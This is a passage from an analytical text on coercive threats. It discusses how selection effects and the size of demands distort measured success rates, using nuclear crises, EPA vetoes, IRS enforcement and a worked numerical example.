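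The three successes are the American threat against Japan in 1945, the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969, and the Cuban missile crisis, in which both sides got part of what they wanted. Sechser and Fuhrmann also count the last two as successes, though they call the Soviet one "feeble". Japan is the clearest case. The United States had already destroyed two cities and was threatening to destroy more, and Japan could not reply in kind, so the threat was not of a single act that would also badly harm the United States. The success therefore fits the theory of threats carried out in parts better than it fits the idea that a single overwhelming threat works.

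### What the counts leave out

A threat that works before anyone makes it publicly may never enter a dataset. The EPA can veto permits that the Army Corps of Engineers issues for filling in wetlands. It vetoed 13 between 1972 and 2010, while the Corps handled more than 1.3 million applications from 1988 to 2010 alone. Daniels concluded as a student that the veto hardly mattered, but a few months into legal practice worked on a case in which the EPA threatened a veto, and the threat drove the whole settlement. The case shows that a count of vetoes misses some of their effect, though a single case cannot show how common this is.

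Daniels suggests looking at how many targets comply as well as how often the agency acts. In 2009, the Internal Revenue Service received nearly 140 million tax returns and recommended 1,269 prosecutions. Most people pay their taxes, so the small number of prosecutions does not necessarily mean that the threat is empty. But when churches openly break the rules and the agency does not act, its inaction is a sign of weakness. High compliance only suggests that a threat works, because people also pay taxes out of habit or duty.

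Lists of imposed sanctions have a related problem, because they omit most of the easy cases, in which the target gives in before any sanction is imposed. Suppose a controller threatens 100 partners with suspension and 60 give in at once. It suspends the other 40, and 12 of those give in later. A list of suspensions would show a success rate of 30 per cent, although 72 of the 100 partners gave in. If the threat of a harsher suspension made 80 partners give in at once, only the 20 most stubborn would appear on the list, and the recorded success rate might well fall.

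Threateners also choose how much to demand. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, finds that greater military power leads a state to make riskier demands, so its threats may fail more often. A state that expects strong resistance asks for less, which makes success more likely. In 1939, Stalin demanded territory from Finland to protect Leningrad and hardly moderated his terms, because he did not believe the Finns would dare to resist. They refused, so the threat failed. Perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died in the war that followed, in which the Soviet Union gained more territory than it had demanded.

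The running example shows how a success rate can mislead. Suppose every partner would lose 50 in a shutdown, so a partner's critical risk is the demand divided by 50. One controller faces partners whose estimates of the chance of a shutdown are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. A second, less frightening controller faces partners whose estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 40 per cent. If the controllers lose nothing when a partner refuses, each chooses the demand that brings in the most on average.

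| | More frightening controller | Less frightening controller |
|---|---|---|
| Best demand | 25 | 10 |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Average gain per threat | 12.5 | 5 |

The success rates are identical, although the first controller's threats are worth two and a half times as much. If it had also demanded only 10, it would have succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Researchers who compare the success rates of nuclear-armed and other states can therefore miss a real advantage unless they also measure what the states demanded.

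A target that knows it is weaker, and cares less about the outcome, can also give way before a crisis begins. Downes and Glaser argue that the states still in a crisis when it turns nuclear are therefore well matched in strength and commitment. In their view, arsenal size no longer predicts who wins because it has already influenced who took part, and the outcome depends on what each side learns about the other during the crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear-armed states make threats only when the stakes are highest and found no evidence that they do, but critics have questioned their measure of the stakes. States also choose whether to build nuclear weapons, and Beardsley notes that ambitious states and those in dangerous places are more likely to do so.

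The 34 per cent success rate for sanctions and the 20 or 30 per cent rate for nuclear powers involve different demands, targets and definitions of success, so comparing them does not show that threats which can be lifted work better.

Comparing targets is more informative when the threatener could not adjust its demand to each one. The law schools come close to this because Congress wrote one rule for all of them. Yale gave in and the two independent schools did not, and the most obvious difference between them is how much each stood to lose. This is good evidence that the target's loss matters, although there were only three schools. Because all three faced the same kind of threat, the comparison cannot show whether a smaller or more gradual threat would have worked better.

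Surprise can also reduce the selection problem. Japan chose to go to war without knowing about the atomic bomb, so it could not have taken the bomb into account. Downes and Glaser expect a large nuclear advantage to help in such cases, and the United States, which had that advantage, succeeded. But Japan was already losing the war, and the Soviet Union attacked it in the same week as the bombings, so even this case cannot isolate the effect of the nuclear threat.
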